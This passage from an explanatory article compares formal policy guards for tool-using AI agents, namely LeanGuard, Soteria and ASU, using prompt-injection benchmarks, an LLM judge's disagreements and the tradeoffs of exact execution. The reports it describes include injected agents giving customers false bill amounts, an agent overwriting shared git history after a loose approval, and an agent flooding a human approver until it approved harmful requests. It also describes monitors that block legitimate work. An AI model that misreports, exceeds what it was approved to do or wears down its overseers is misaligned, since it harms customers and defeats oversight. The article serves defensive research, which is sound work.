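In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at 75%. Across the whole benchmark, 289 attacks still succeeded with LeanGuard, but none involved a call that changed anything. LeanGuard doesn't check the agent's replies, and the harm was in those replies, such as one that gave a false bill amount.

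### When a model judge disagreed

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, also reviewed the τ²-bench sessions and flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed:

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge disputed a recorded confirmation | 71 |
| LeanGuard's policy had no rule on the matter | 69 |
| The judge lacked facts that LeanGuard had | 37 |
| The call only read data | 5 |

In several of the 37 cases, an agent turned on roaming for a customer's phone. LeanGuard allowed this because the system reported that the phone was abroad, but the judge didn't have that report.

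Some of the errors came from the confirmations rather than the judge. Another model generated them by simulating the customer's approval screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. In one case, it left out the customer's price limit. The 69 calls without a rule included premature transfers to human staff, which the benchmark's written policy restricts but the Lean version doesn't mention. A model judge can therefore help find omissions in a formal policy, even if its verdicts are too unreliable to replace one.

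### Checking the result as well

Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues present in *SOTERIA* (2026), also checks the contract after a call. Before the call, it checks the tool's preconditions and the policy. Afterwards, it checks that the call returned the result the contract specifies, such as a confirmation number for a payment. If the result doesn't match, the contract is evidently wrong, and Soteria stops the whole run. However, this check can catch an inaccurate contract only after the call has had its effects, and only if the returned result shows the problem.

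In tests on 207 tasks with four models, no executed call broke Soteria's specifications. Writing the specifications took a few hours for each benchmark. While auditing the results, however, He et al. had to correct rules they had encoded wrongly and add missing ones.

### Is exactness worth the loss of flexibility?

These systems get their guarantees largely by refusing the most useful tools. A shell, for example, is useful because it can run almost any program, but this also means that no short contract can describe its effects. Missing information leads to refusals too. In one of Ferrando's tests, a monitor that received only part of the record blocked both legitimate reports because it had no evidence that anyone had approved them.

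How much an agent loses this way depends on its work. A customer service agent with a fixed set of tools may lose very little, as the τ²-bench results suggest. Capable coding agents can often replace a complicated command with a simpler one. Software can sometimes find a permitted alternative too. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 denials caused by a call's arguments, LeanGuard found a permitted version of the call in 88 of them, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. But a coding agent has no simple substitute for running a project's own tests, so the objection is strongest for that task.

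Exact execution also doesn't help when the approval was a mistake. Auto mode's classifier treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history on a shared server. The command that ran was the one approved, so its digest would have matched. Kodathala and colleagues found that even with ASU, an agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time.

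This second problem seems more serious, because refusing more commands won't make up for a rule nobody thought to write. Exact execution still makes such mistakes easier to trace. If the approved and executed calls are identical in the records, investigators can rule out a parsing error or a later change to the call, and look for the mistake in the policy, the contract or the approver's judgement.
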